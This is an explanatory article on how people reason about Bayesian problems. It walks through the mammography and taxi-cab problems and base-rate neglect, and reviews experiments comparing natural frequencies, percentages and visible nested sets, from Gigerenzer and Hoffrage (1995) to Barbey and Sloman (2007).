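# Natural frequencies, hard-to-read fonts and errors in Bayesian reasoning: the experimental evidence

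## Bayes' theorem, base-rate neglect and the two formats

Bayesian reasoning means revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. Doctors do it when a test comes back positive, and jurors do it when a witness identifies a car. Bayes' theorem, which dates back to a 1763 essay by Thomas Bayes, determines how large the revision should be, and psychologists have compared people's answers with it since the 1960s. On many word problems, most people's answers are far from correct. Two of the remedies psychologists have proposed change only how the information in a problem is presented. One states the numbers as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within a single population, instead of percentages. The other prints the problem in a disfluent font, which is hard to read because of its shape, size or faint colour.

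### A positive mammogram

The classic problem in this field concerns breast cancer screening. In the version from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), a forty-year-old woman who takes part in routine screening has a 1% probability of breast cancer. The probability of a positive mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) is 80% if she has the disease and 9.6% if she does not. The task is to estimate the probability that a woman of this age who tests positive at screening has breast cancer.

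Most people, including physicians, guess far too high. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians interpret mammograms when deciding whether a breast lump needs a biopsy, and Gigerenzer and Hoffrage adapted their problem from his. They report that 95 out of 100 physicians put the probability of cancer between 70% and 80%, when the correct figure is just under 8%. Eddy concluded that such errors threaten the quality of medical care.

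A guess of 75% is close to the 80% given in the problem, but that 80% is the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, and the problem asks for the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer. The two can differ greatly when a disease is rare. Here 99 women in 100 are healthy, so a modest false-positive rate among them produces many more positive results than a good detection rate among the few who have cancer.

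### The calculation with percentages

The base rate is how common the condition is before anyone has evidence about the individual case, here 1%. The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of people with the condition who test positive (80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of people without the condition who test positive (9.6%). The solver has to use these three numbers to derive the posterior probability, which is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is known.

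Write H for the hypothesis that the woman has cancer, D for the data (her positive mammogram), and p(D|H) for the probability of D if H is true. Bayes' theorem is then:

p(H|D) = p(H) × p(D|H) / [p(H) × p(D|H) + p(not-H) × p(D|not-H)]

Above the division sign stands the probability that a woman has cancer and also tests positive. Below it stands that same probability plus the probability that she is healthy and tests positive, so the lower part covers every way of getting a positive result. As Jacobs (2021), in *On the Significance of Information*, points out, the problem states neither of these joint probabilities, and the solver has to work out both:

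- cancer and a positive result: 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008
- no cancer and a positive result: 0.99 × 0.096 ≈ 0.095
- any positive result: 0.008 + 0.095 = 0.103
- posterior probability: 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078, or 7.8%

A positive result raises the probability of cancer almost eightfold, but from only 1%, so more than nine in ten women with a positive mammogram do not have it. If half of all women had the disease, the probability after a positive result would be 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.048), or about 89%, and the physicians' answers would have been a little low. Psychologists call it base-rate neglect when someone gives the base rate too little weight, or none, in judging the posterior probability.

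### The same facts as natural frequencies

Among 1,000 women of the same age, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 get a positive mammogram. Of the 990 who do not have breast cancer, 95 also get a positive mammogram. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive (8 + 95) have breast cancer, which is again 7.8%.

The disease and the test are the same as before (95 is 9.6% of 990, rounded), but the question is slightly different. The answer in the frequency version is a number of women out of a group, whereas in the percentage version it is the chance that one particular woman has cancer.

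Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained the simpler calculation with an imaginary doctor in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a particular symptom, as did 95 of the other 990. To judge how likely a new patient with the symptom is to have the disease, she needs to remember only that 8 people had both the symptom and the disease and 95 had the symptom without the disease. She doesn't need to remember how many people she has seen or how common the disease is. Observing cases as they come, without deciding in advance how many sick and how many healthy people to examine, is called natural sampling, and the resulting counts are natural frequencies.

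She can ignore the base rate because both of her tallies already contain it. The 8 is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.80, and it is small largely because only 10 people in 1,000 were ill. The 95 is 1,000 × 0.99 × 0.096. Substituting these products into 8 / (8 + 95) and cancelling the 1,000 gives Bayes' theorem as above. If the disease were twice as common, she would have met about 16 sick people with the symptom and 94 healthy ones, and 16 / (16 + 94) would give her the new answer, 14.5%, without her having to consider the base rate separately. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore called neglect of base rates "perfectly rational" under natural sampling.

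Natural frequencies reduce the arithmetic to one addition and one division of whole numbers. With percentages, the solver also needs a subtraction (to get from 1% to 99%) and two multiplications, and most of the steps involve decimals.

Anyone can check on paper that the arithmetic is simpler with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also assumed that the human mind evolved to work on counts of events as people meet them, since percentages became a common notation only in the nineteenth century. They argued that a pocket calculator built for decimal numbers would fail if given binary ones, but the failure would not show that it has no procedure for multiplying. In the same way, poor answers to problems in percentages would not show that people lack any capacity for Bayesian reasoning. This is a hypothesis about the mind and its history, and the arithmetic could be simpler for everyone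 even if the hypothesis were false.

### Counts that are not natural frequencies

Whole numbers of people are not always natural frequencies. Suppose a researcher recruits 1,000 women with breast cancer and 1,000 without it and gives all of them a mammogram. Of the women with cancer, 800 test positive; of those without it, 96 do. Dividing 800 by 800 + 96 gives 89%, which is correct for a population in which half the women are ill, as in the researcher's sample. To recover the 8 and 95 positive results per 1,000 women in the screening population, the solver has to multiply 800 by 0.01 and 96 by 0.99. The percentage version requires the same two multiplications.

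Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), in *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning*, described two ways of arriving at counts that lack the base rate. Researchers who fix the size of each group beforehand, as they usually do in experiments on a treatment, never record the base rate. Researchers who begin with natural frequencies can lose it by normalising them, which means rescaling every group to the same total. If the 10 women with cancer and the 990 without it are both rescaled to 1,000, the numbers no longer show that one group is much larger than the other. Percentages do the same with a common total of 100. A sentence such as "80% of women with breast cancer test positive" describes how many women test positive, but it still leaves the solver with the long calculation.

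| | Percentages | Normalised counts | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer | 1% | 10 of 1,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Positive results among women with cancer | 80% | 800 of 1,000 | 8 of 10 |
| Positive results among women without cancer | 9.6% | 96 of 1,000 | 95 of 990 |
| What remains to be done | Multiply by the base rates, add, divide | Multiply by the base rates, add, divide | Add, divide |

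Researchers have often missed this distinction. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage first wrote of "frequency formats" but changed the term to "natural frequencies" in the late 1990s because colleagues thought the original covered frequencies of any kind. The confusion continued under the new name. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) discussed two publications from that year. One concluded that patients and health professionals understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, and the other that natural frequencies were not the best way to convey the benefits and harms of a treatment. He attributed the contradiction to the publications' definitions rather than their data.

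### How base-rate neglect became a standard error

Psychologists at first thought people were fairly good at Bayesian reasoning, though too cautious. In a typical experiment of the 1960s, participants watched an experimenter draw poker chips from one of two bags with different mixtures of colours, and judged which bag the chips were coming from. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people usually revised their probabilities less than Bayes' theorem prescribes. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), Edwards described these revisions as orderly and roughly proportional to the correct ones, but too small. People needed between two and five observations to revise as far as they should have after one. He thought that they understood each piece of evidence well enough but combined the pieces incorrectly.

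Within a few years Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had reversed this picture, writing in 1972 that a person who evaluates evidence is "not Bayesian at all". The experiment that did most to support them appeared in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1973). Participants read short personality sketches, which they were told came at random from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each man was to be an engineer. One group learned that the pool held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other learned the reverse. By Bayes' theorem, this change should multiply the odds that any given man is an engineer by 5.44, so if a sketch justifies a probability of 50% in the first pool, it justifies about 84% in the second. The average judgments were 50% and 55%.

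The same people used the base rate correctly when they had no other information. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, one group put the probability that he was an engineer at 30% and the other at 70%. The experimenters also invented a description that gave no clue to the man's profession: Dick was 30, married, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The median answer for him was 50% in both groups, so even worthless evidence was enough to make people neglect the base rate. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, which they called representativeness, was that people judge how probable it is that a man is an engineer by how much he resembles their idea of one, and this resemblance does not depend on how many engineers there are.

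Resemblance cannot be the whole explanation, because people make the same error when no stereotype is involved. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, opened with a problem about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says that the cab was Green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The probability that the cab was Green and the witness called it Green is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The probability that it was Blue and the witness called it Green is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The chance that the cab was Green is therefore 0.12 / 0.29, or 41%. The most common answer was 80%, which is just the witness's accuracy, and only about one person in ten gave an answer near 41%. The pattern stayed the same when the order of the facts or the majority colour changed.

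Bar-Hillel proposed that people ignore the base rate because they think it is irrelevant. She cited an experiment by Don Lyon and Paul Slovic in which participants chose among arguments about what mattered in the problem. Half of them chose the argument that only the witness mattered, although the options included the correct one, that both the witness and the base rate mattered. She also found that people do use a base rate when they can interpret it as a cause of the outcome. In 1980 she called the robustness and generality of the fallacy "matters of established fact", and Eddy soon reported the same error among physicians, where the stakes were obvious.

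Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had oversold the fallacy, and that people almost always give base rates some weight, and more when they have learned them from experience. Kahneman and Tversky's figures partly support him. The five-point gap between their groups was statistically reliable, so participants did not ignore the base rate entirely, but it was far smaller than the 34 points that a 50% sketch called for. Jacobs notes that animals, children and adults in prenumerate societies can draw sound probabilistic inferences from events they have observed. People seem to struggle mainly with problems that give them a written summary of the statistics, and an author can change the wording of such a summary.

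Kahneman and Tversky had already noticed that frequencies have advantages. According to *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* (Navarrete and Mandel, 2016), a third wave of researchers in the 1990s, including Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, pressed for the use of frequencies as a practical remedy.

### Intuitive and deliberate thinking

Many psychologists distinguish quick, intuitive thinking, which takes little effort, from slow, deliberate thinking, in which people can apply a rule or check a first impression. In the mammography problem, the 80% comes to mind at once, but asking how many healthy women also test positive takes deliberation.

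Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, describe how some researchers apply this distinction to natural frequencies. The nested sets account holds that any presentation helps if it clearly shows which groups are contained in which others. One version of the account holds that people are prompted to deliberate when they clearly see that the 8 are among the 10 and the 10 are among the 1,000. The ecological rationality account holds that natural frequencies help because they simplify the calculation and match the way people have long encountered statistical information. Whichever account is right, the share of correct answers in the first experiments rose from 16% with percentages to 46% with natural frequencies.

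The case for a disfluent font depends much more on the distinction, because hard-to-read print does not make the problem any simpler. Its proponents suppose that the effort of reading makes people distrust their first answer and think again. They reported the benefit on short arithmetic puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer but that most adults can solve once they stop to check. Someone who slows down over the mammography problem in percentages still has to work out which numbers to multiply.

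## The 1995 experiments that introduced natural frequencies

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested natural frequencies on sixty paid students at the University of Salzburg in Austria. The 39 women and 21 men had a median age of 21 and came from ten disciplines, mostly psychology. None knew Bayes' theorem, and nobody taught it to them. Each student worked on 15 problems twice, usually a week apart, with the numbers in a different form the second time.

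The set included the mammography problem and the cab problem. In other problems, the students had to judge how likely a drunk driver is to have an accident, or how likely a man wearing a Rolex is to be a pimp. The correct answers ranged from 0.03%, for the chance that a professor will commit suicide, to 92%, for the chance that a ball marked with a star is red, so nobody could do well by always guessing low.

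### Formats, menus and scoring

The students answered the percentage versions with a percentage. In the natural frequency versions, they gave an estimate for a new sample of people by filling in the blanks in "___ out of ___".

The doctor in the society without writing needed only two counts, so a problem in natural frequencies could leave out the base rate and might be easier just because there is less to read. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore varied the choice of facts, which they called the menu, separately from the format. The standard menu consists of the base rate, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The short menu consists of how common it is to have cancer and test positive (the joint event) and how common positive tests are overall. In percentages these are 0.8% and 10.3%, and the solver only has to divide the first by the second to get 7.8%. In natural frequencies they are 8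 of 1,000 and 103 of 1,000, so the short menu only saves the solver from adding 8 and 95.

Half of the students received the standard menu in percentages and the short menu in natural frequencies. The other half received the reverse, so thirty people answered each version of each problem.

The students wrote down their reasoning as they went, including sums and drawings. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage counted an answer as Bayesian only if the number matched the correct answer, allowing for rounding to a full percentage point (between 7% and 8% for the mammography problem). The written working also had to contain a correct calculation, an accepted shortcut or an equivalent drawing, so lucky guesses did not count. Students were not penalized for a slip in the final division.

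| Version | Numbers in the mammography problem | Bayesian answers, all 15 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages, standard menu | 1%; 80%; 9.6% | 69 of 433 (16%) |
| Percentages, short menu | 10.3%; 0.8% | 126 of 450 (28%) |
| Natural frequencies, standard menu | 10 of 1,000; 8 of 10; 95 of 990 | 204 of 445 (46%) |
| Natural frequencies, short menu | 103 of 1,000; 8 of 1,000 | 221 of 446 (50%) |

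Psychologists now call the rise from 16% to 46% with the standard menu the facilitation effect. The standard percentage version had the lowest share of Bayesian solutions in all 15 problems. The amount of reading cannot explain the gap, because both standard versions contain three facts. The short menu added 12 percentage points with percentages and only 4 with natural frequencies, roughly as expected from the arithmetic it saves in each case.

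### Why later papers give different figures

Some later papers report the result as 48% and 22%. Those figures match the same experiment with the two menus pooled (425 of 891 answers with natural frequencies and 195 of 883 with percentages). The pair 46% and 16% is more useful for most purposes, since people are rarely given the joint events directly. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) also give 46% for physicians who received frequencies, but that figure comes from a different study.

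Hafenbrädl and Hoffrage (2015), in *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences*, arrived at another pair of figures, 38.5% and 16.9%. They combined the standard-menu answers from 1995 with answers that 440 business students and managers gave to four business problems in a later study. They also ignored the written working and accepted as correct any answer within one percentage point of the right one.

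All of the 1995 figures are percentages of answers, not of students. The 445 answers in the main natural frequency condition came from only 30 students, so a few able students could have noticeably raised the percentage. The students also had a lot of practice, and Bayesian answers across all versions rose from 30% in the first session to 38% in the second. For the simplest study design, Jacobs estimates that the later literature averages 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities.

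### Percentages that describe groups

The percentages in this first study gave probabilities for a single person. People may struggle with being told that a woman with breast cancer has an 80% probability of testing positive, and do better when told that 80% of women with breast cancer test positive. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage examined this in their Study 2, which they had run before Study 1.

Fifteen students at the University of Konstanz in Germany worked on 24 problems, each with three different menus, over six one-hour sessions. Half the problems contained probabilities for a single person, and half contained relative frequencies, meaning percentages of a group. The question always concerned a single case. The students gave 66 Bayesian answers out of 540 (12%) with probabilities and 60 out of 540 (11%) with relative frequencies.

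Describing groups instead of individuals, which still requires readers to do the multiplications, was therefore not enough to produce the benefit. Fifteen students are too few to rule out a small advantage, but performance was slightly worse with the group descriptions. The study left open whether percentages would work better if the question were also about a group.

Study 2 also shows how poorly the students understood problems in percentages. Each student solved every problem under three menus, which gave 360 sets of three answers. Students used the same method throughout in only 16 of these sets. The highest and lowest answers that a student gave to the same problem differed by 40.5 percentage points on average. Students improved slowly with practice without feedback. With the standard menu, the share of Bayesian answers rose from 4% in the first three sessions to 8% in the last three.

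### Wrong strategies and useful shortcuts

The Salzburg students had written down their working, so Gigerenzer and Hoffrage could often see how an answer had gone wrong. The most common mistake was to give the joint probability of the condition and the evidence. In the mammography problem, this means multiplying 1% by 80% and answering 0.8%, which is only the numerator of Bayes' theorem. Students made this mistake in 253 of the 1,774 answers in Study 1, and in another 119 they started from the joint probability and adjusted it slightly.

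In 103 answers the student gave the hit rate, here 80%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage named this strategy "Fisherian" because it resembles a common misreading of the statistician Ronald Fisher's significance tests. Another 34 answers came from subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate (80% − 9.6% = 70.4%). Both strategies leave out the base rate and give a number within the range that most of Eddy's physicians chose.

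Students in Study 1 neglected the false-alarm rate about as often as the base rate, in 31% of cases against 32% by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's count. Someone who answers 0.8%, for example, has used the base rate but left out the healthy women who test positive. Students gave the hit rate, or a slightly adjusted version of it, as their answer in 55 cases with natural frequencies and 99 with percentages, even though they could have picked out "8 of 10" just as easily.

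Some students found ways to avoid part of the calculation without losing much accuracy. The rare-event shortcut works when very few people have the condition. Almost everyone is then healthy, so the solver can skip multiplying the false-alarm rate by the share of healthy people:

- full calculation: 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%
- rare-event shortcut: 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.096) ≈ 7.7%

If the hit rate is close to 100%, the solver can also use the base rate in place of the product of base rate and hit rate. And if false alarms greatly outnumber true detections, dividing true detections by false alarms gives nearly the right answer (8/95 is 8.4%). When all three conditions hold, the answer is approximately the base rate divided by the false-alarm rate. In Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's example, an applicant for a US green card tests positive for HIV. The base rate is 0.2%, the hit rate 99%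 and the false-alarm rate 2%. The shortcut gives 0.2/2, or 10%, and Bayes' theorem gives 9%.

The rare-event shortcut does not help with natural frequencies, because the problem already gives the number of healthy women who test positive, 95. Students did sometimes compare true detections directly with false alarms. Nine of the thirty students who saw the standard frequency version of the suicide problem did this. That problem compares 36 people with 120,000, so the resulting error is too small to notice.

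One participant, given a problem in percentages, invented a method that used no formula. He drew a beam to represent all possible cases and cut a piece off the right end in proportion to the base rate. He then cut a share of that piece equal to the hit rate, and a share of the rest of the beam equal to the false-alarm rate. Dividing the length of the first slice by the combined length of both slices gives the posterior probability, just as Bayes' theorem does.

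### Simpler arithmetic and an evolved mind

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage explained their results by distinguishing the procedure a person follows (a "cognitive algorithm") from the notation the numbers are in (an "information format"). Two notations can contain the same information but require very different amounts of work. Long division, for example, is much harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic numerals. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage used a pocket calculator to make the same comparison, and they thought psychologists had been testing people in the wrong notation for decades.

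The ecological rationality account combines this claim about calculation with the claim that human minds evolved to work on counts. In support of the evolutionary claim, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage pointed out that bumblebees, ducks, rats and ants track changing frequencies well when foraging, and that people are sensitive to how often they have met particular words and letters.

The experiments support the claim about calculation much more directly than the claim about evolution. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that natural frequencies would help, that the short menu would help with percentages but make no difference with natural frequencies, and that percentages of groups would be no better than probabilities. They derived all of these predictions by comparing the calculations, so a psychologist who thought evolution had given people no statistical ability could have made the same ones.

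The students also read printed totals, whereas an evolved procedure would have had to work on events that people experienced one at a time. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that the same formula applies to the final tally as to the running record. They are right about the arithmetic, but this does not show that reading "8 of 10" triggers an evolved ability. The calculator analogy has a similar limit, because people could succeed with a notation that needs only school arithmetic without having a built-in procedure for Bayesian reasoning.

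### Cosmides and Tooby's stronger hypothesis

Cosmides and Tooby (1996), in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, based their account on evolution. Their "frequentist hypothesis" is that at least one of the mind's mechanisms for reasoning under uncertainty follows rules of probability such as Bayes' theorem, but takes in and produces frequencies. They did not think that all such reasoning works this way.

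Their argument starts from what our ancestors could observe. Nobody can see that today's hunt in the north canyon has a 25% chance of success, because the hunt will either succeed or fail. But people could remember that 5 of the last 20 hunts there had succeeded. Keeping the counts is also more useful than converting them to 25%. A hunter can tell how much experience the figure is based on, update it to 5 of 21 after another failure, and separate summer hunts from winter ones if the season later proves to matter.

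To test the hypothesis, Cosmides and Tooby used a problem that Casscells and colleagues had given to staff and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it has a "false positive rate" of 5%. The task is to find the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease. If the test detects every real case, 1,000 people will include one true positive and about 50 false positives, so the answer is 1/51, or about 2%. At Harvard, 18% gave this answer and 45% answered 95%.

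Cosmides and Tooby gave each participant one problem, with 25 Stanford students in each condition. With the original wording, 12% were correct. When the problem gave the facts as counts and asked how many of the people who test positive have the disease, 72% of one group and 80% of another were correct, an average of 76%. Another group worked with a grid of 100 squares and a disease that affected 1 person in 100. They circled squares to mark the sick and filled in squares to mark the positive tests. In this group, 92% were correct, or 84% under stricter scoring that counts as wrong the two students who forgot to mark the sick person as positive.

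Switching to counts explains only part of the jump from 12% to 76%. The original problem did not include the hit rate, and many students misunderstood "false positive rate" as the share of positive results that are wrong, which would make 95% the correct answer. Cosmides and Tooby confirmed this misunderstanding by raising the rate to 40%, and 60% of students then answered "60%". When they supplied the hit rate and explained the 5% clearly, but kept it as a percentage, 36% of students were correct. The fairer comparison is therefore between 36% and 76%.

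Cosmides and Tooby also separated two changes that Gigerenzer and Hoffrage had made together in Study 1, where the natural frequency versions had both counts in the text and a count as the answer. Pooled over nine conditions, the shares of correct answers were:

| | Facts as counts | Facts as percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a count | 73% | 59% |
| Answer as the chance for one person | 56% | 38% |

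Both changes helped independently, and changing the question helped slightly more. This qualifies the finding from Konstanz. Percentages of a group may not help people judge a single case, but people who are given percentages do better when they have to answer with a number out of a total.

These scores are much higher than the 46% in Salzburg, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Cosmides and Tooby scored only the final answer, and their arithmetic was very easy, with one sick person and a test that never misses a case. Their counts were also not quite natural frequencies. They wrote that 50 of every 1,000 healthy people test positive, although a sample of 1,000 would contain only 999 healthy people. The disease is so rare that this changes the expected number of false positives by only 0.05, which hardly affects the answer.

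Nine students solved the clarified problem when it was stated in percentages. Seven of them left calculations, and all seven had, on their own, imagined a population and counted the people in each group. The only student in that condition whose notes showed an attempt at Bayes' formula wrongly answered 99.905%. Students who saw only counts were more likely to treat 49.95 healthy people with positive tests as 49, which Cosmides and Tooby took as a sign that they were thinking of whole individuals.

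Cosmides and Tooby concluded that psychologists had decided too quickly that people are not Bayesians. *Ending the Rationality Wars*, a philosophical reply, argues that the dispute between evolutionary psychologists and the followers of Kahneman and Tversky is mostly rhetorical, with little disagreement between their core claims.

The experiments show that many people without training can solve a Bayesian problem when it is presented in a suitable form. It is much less certain that they use an evolved mechanism, since Cosmides and Tooby allowed that the mechanism might do no arithmetic beyond counting. The difficult part would then be working out which groups of people overlap, and according to the nested sets account, natural frequencies help only because they make those groups easy to see.

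## Is it the counting or the visible subsets?

According to the nested sets account, people solve a problem in natural frequencies because they can see which groups lie inside which, and counts are only one way of showing this. Barbey and Sloman (2007) defended this view in a long review, *Base-rate respect*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with replies from many of the researchers involved.

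Barbey and Sloman explain base-rate neglect by distinguishing intuitive from deliberate thinking. Intuition works by association, so a positive mammogram brings cancer to mind and the answer ends up close to the hit rate. Deliberate thinking can perform simple operations on sets, such as picking out the women who tested positive and then finding the share of them who have cancer. Barbey and Sloman think most people can do this, but only once they see the problem as a collection of cases. A sentence about one woman's probability of cancer encourages an "inside view", in which the reader considers her characteristics, while "10 out of every 1,000 women" encourages an "outside view", in which she is one member of a group.

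The idea goes back to a 1983 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, and it applies to more than Bayesian problems. Barbey and Sloman cite a 1989 experiment on logic by Newstead. People who read "Some A are not B" wrongly inferred "Some B are not A" in 90% of their responses, but in fewer than 5% when circles represented the two groups. This shows that a picture of sets can prevent errors even when there is nothing to count. It isn't evidence against the ecological rationality account, which doesn't cover logic puzzles.

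The two accounts are hard to tell apart on Bayesian problems, because natural frequencies always come with visible subsets. Psychologists therefore looked for problems that had visible subsets but no frequencies, or frequencies but no visible subsets.

### Four versions of the mammography problem

In one of the replies, Barton, Mousavi and Stevens pointed out that researchers often confuse two independent choices. The author of a problem can describe one woman or many women, and can give normalised numbers or numbers that keep the base rate. Numbers that keep the base rate state directly how often cancer and a positive test occur together, as they would if someone had simply counted patients. The notation is a separate matter, since percentages, decimals and pairs of whole numbers are possible in every version. Here is their grid with whole numbers throughout:

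| | Normalised | Naturally sampled |
|---|---|---|
| One woman | She has 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer. With cancer, she has 800 chances in 1,000 of testing positive; without it, 96 in 1,000. | She has 10 chances in 1,000 of having cancer, 8 in 1,000 of having cancer and testing positive, and 95 in 1,000 of testing positive without cancer. |
| Many women | 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer. Of every 1,000 with cancer, 800 test positive; of every 1,000 without it, 96 do. | Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, 8 have cancer and test positive, and 95 test positive without cancer. |

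Both versions on the right allow the short calculation, 8 / (8 + 95), while both on the left require the long one. Only the version at the bottom right uses natural frequencies.

The 1995 facilitation effect comes from comparing the top left of this grid with the bottom right, so it cannot show which of the two changes mattered. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's other conditions give some indication. Percentages of groups (bottom left) did not help the Konstanz students, but the short menu in percentages (top right) helped those in Salzburg, even though it described one woman. The short menu in natural frequencies helped the Salzburg students much more, but it also differed from the percentage version in its notation and its question.

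### Chances of a single event

Girotto and Gonzalez (2001), in *Solving probabilistic and statistical problems*, removed the difference in notation by stating probabilities as "chances", as in "a lottery ticket has one chance in a million". In their problem, a person had 4 chances out of 100 of having an infection. Three of those 4 chances were associated with a positive test, as were 12 of the 96 chances of not having the infection. A person who tested positive therefore had 3 chances out of 15, or 20%, of being infected.

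They gave this problem to 80 undergraduates at the University of Provence. Half had to state directly, as a number of chances out of a total, how likely it was that Pierre, who had tested positive, was infected. Only 8% were correct. The others had to say how many of the 100 chances were chances of a positive test, and how many of those went with an infection. This splits the calculation into two steps, and 43% were correct. When the problem gave frequencies instead of chances, 18% answered the direct question correctly and 58% answered the two-step question correctly.

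Girotto and Gonzalez concluded that people without training can reason about a single event if they can see the subsets and the question makes them consider the right ones. They thought this contradicted the hypothesis that the mind handles only frequencies. People did better with frequencies than with chances, by 10 points on one question and 15 on the other, but neither difference was statistically reliable. However, only 40 people answered each question about chances, so a real advantage of that size could easily have gone undetected.

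The students behind the 18% figure had natural frequencies, yet they did only about as well as the Salzburg students who had percentages. This agrees with Cosmides and Tooby's finding that the form of the question matters at least as much as the form of the facts.

In another experiment, Girotto and Gonzalez kept the frequencies but changed which ones they reported. The problem gave the number of uninfected people who tested negative (84) instead of the number who tested positive (12), so solvers had to subtract 84 from the 96 uninfected people. The share of correct answers fell from 53% to 35%. They also tried frequencies from separate samples, which solvers can't add together without first adjusting for the base rate. None of the 20 people given this version solved it, nor did any of the 20 given ordinary probabilities.

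The subtraction result is hard to explain with a simple version of the nested sets account. The groups were just as easy to see as before, yet one extra step of arithmetic lowered performance by 18 points. Barbey and Sloman explain it by saying that the problem must be divided into the particular groups the answer requires. That brings their account close to the view that natural frequencies help by making the arithmetic easier.

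### Hiding and showing the subsets

Macchi (2000), in *Partitive formulation of information in probabilistic problems*, varied the structure of the text separately from the format of the numbers. Her "partitive" versions divided one population into parts and those parts into smaller parts, while the "non-partitive" versions did not. Thirty people worked on each version. According to Barbey and Sloman, 40% were correct with partitive frequencies and 3% with non-partitive ones. For the probability of a single event, 33% or 36% were correct with the partitive text, depending on the wording, and 6% with the non-partitive text.

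Sloman and colleagues (2003), in *Frequency illusions and other fallacies*, set out to repeat Cosmides and Tooby's results. Of the 25 people given ordinary probabilities, 20% answered correctly, compared with 51% of the 45 given natural frequencies. Another 48 people read a problem about a single event that made the subsets clear, and 48% answered correctly. That problem asked for the chance that "a person found to have a positive test result" had the disease, so the reader could think of anyone in the sample. In a later experiment, 33 people were given frequencies that did not form subsets, and 21% answered correctly.

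Together with the figures for the two-step question from Girotto and Gonzalez, these results fill in most of the grid:

| Correct answers | Subsets hidden, single event | Subsets hidden, frequencies | Subsets visible, single event | Subsets visible, frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girotto and Gonzalez | 0% | 0% | 43% | 58% |
| Macchi | 6% | 3% | 36% | 40% |
| Sloman and colleagues | 20% | 21% | 48% | 51% |

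Making the subsets visible raised scores by 28 to 58 percentage points. Frequencies made almost no difference when the subsets were hidden, and added 3 to 15 points when the subsets were visible. These comparisons are rough, since some rows combine figures from separate experiments and the questions varied. For example, the group of Macchi's that scored 6% had to give the final probability directly, while her other groups stated the two numbers in the answer separately.

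Evans and colleagues (2000), in *Frequency versus probability formats in statistical word problems*, found only a small benefit even when they compared natural frequencies with ordinary probabilities. With natural frequencies, 35% of 43 people answered correctly, compared with 24% of 42 with probabilities, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They wrote that they were "not convinced that it is frequency information per se" that helps. When Sloman and colleagues repeated their frequency condition with 48 new people, only 31% answered correctly, which was not reliably better than with probabilities.

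One experiment by Sloman and colleagues comes closer than the others to separating the effect of visible subsets from that of easier arithmetic. They gave 25 people the ordinary probabilities and a diagram with circles for the people with the disease and the people with a positive test. The numbers in the text still required the long calculation, but 12 people (48%) solved the problem, compared with 5 (20%) of those who had no diagram. This fits the nested sets account well, although the numbers of people are small.

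### What the 1995 equations already contained

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought their critics had rediscovered an explanation that they themselves had published in 1995. In their reply, *The role of representation in Bayesian reasoning* (2007), they went back to three equations from the original article. Percentages and normalised counts require Bayes' theorem in full. With natural frequencies it shrinks to

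p(H|D) = a / (a + b)

where a is the number of people who have both the disease and a positive test, and b is the number who test positive without having the disease. For the short menu in percentages, the equation is

p(H|D) = p(D&H) / p(D)

In both short equations, the group above the division sign is part of the group below it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that this is all "nested sets" means. They had derived their 1995 predictions from these equations, and Barbey and Sloman had presented some of the predicted findings as evidence against them.

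Several critics had objected that some kinds of frequency did not help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage attributed this objection to the familiar confusion between natural frequencies and frequencies in general. In Girotto and Gonzalez's experiment, nobody could solve the problem with separate samples, but those samples contained normalised frequencies, so the 1995 analysis predicts a poor result there too. Jacobs, whose doctoral thesis Gigerenzer reviewed, found the same confusion in the literature.

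The chance format was new to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, but they denied that chances were probabilities in the ordinary sense. A probability of 12/96 stays the same when simplified to 1/8, but if someone simplifies "12 chances out of 96" to "1 chance out of 8", the solver no longer has the 12 to add to the 3. Chances use the same numbers as natural frequencies, so the equation with a and b predicts that they help about as much.

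Barbey and Sloman argue that chances and natural frequencies differ in meaning. A full pack of cards gives 4 chances in 52 of drawing an ace, regardless of earlier draws, whereas a natural frequency is a count of what someone has observed. Both sides can be right, because chances can refer to a single event and still allow the simple calculation.

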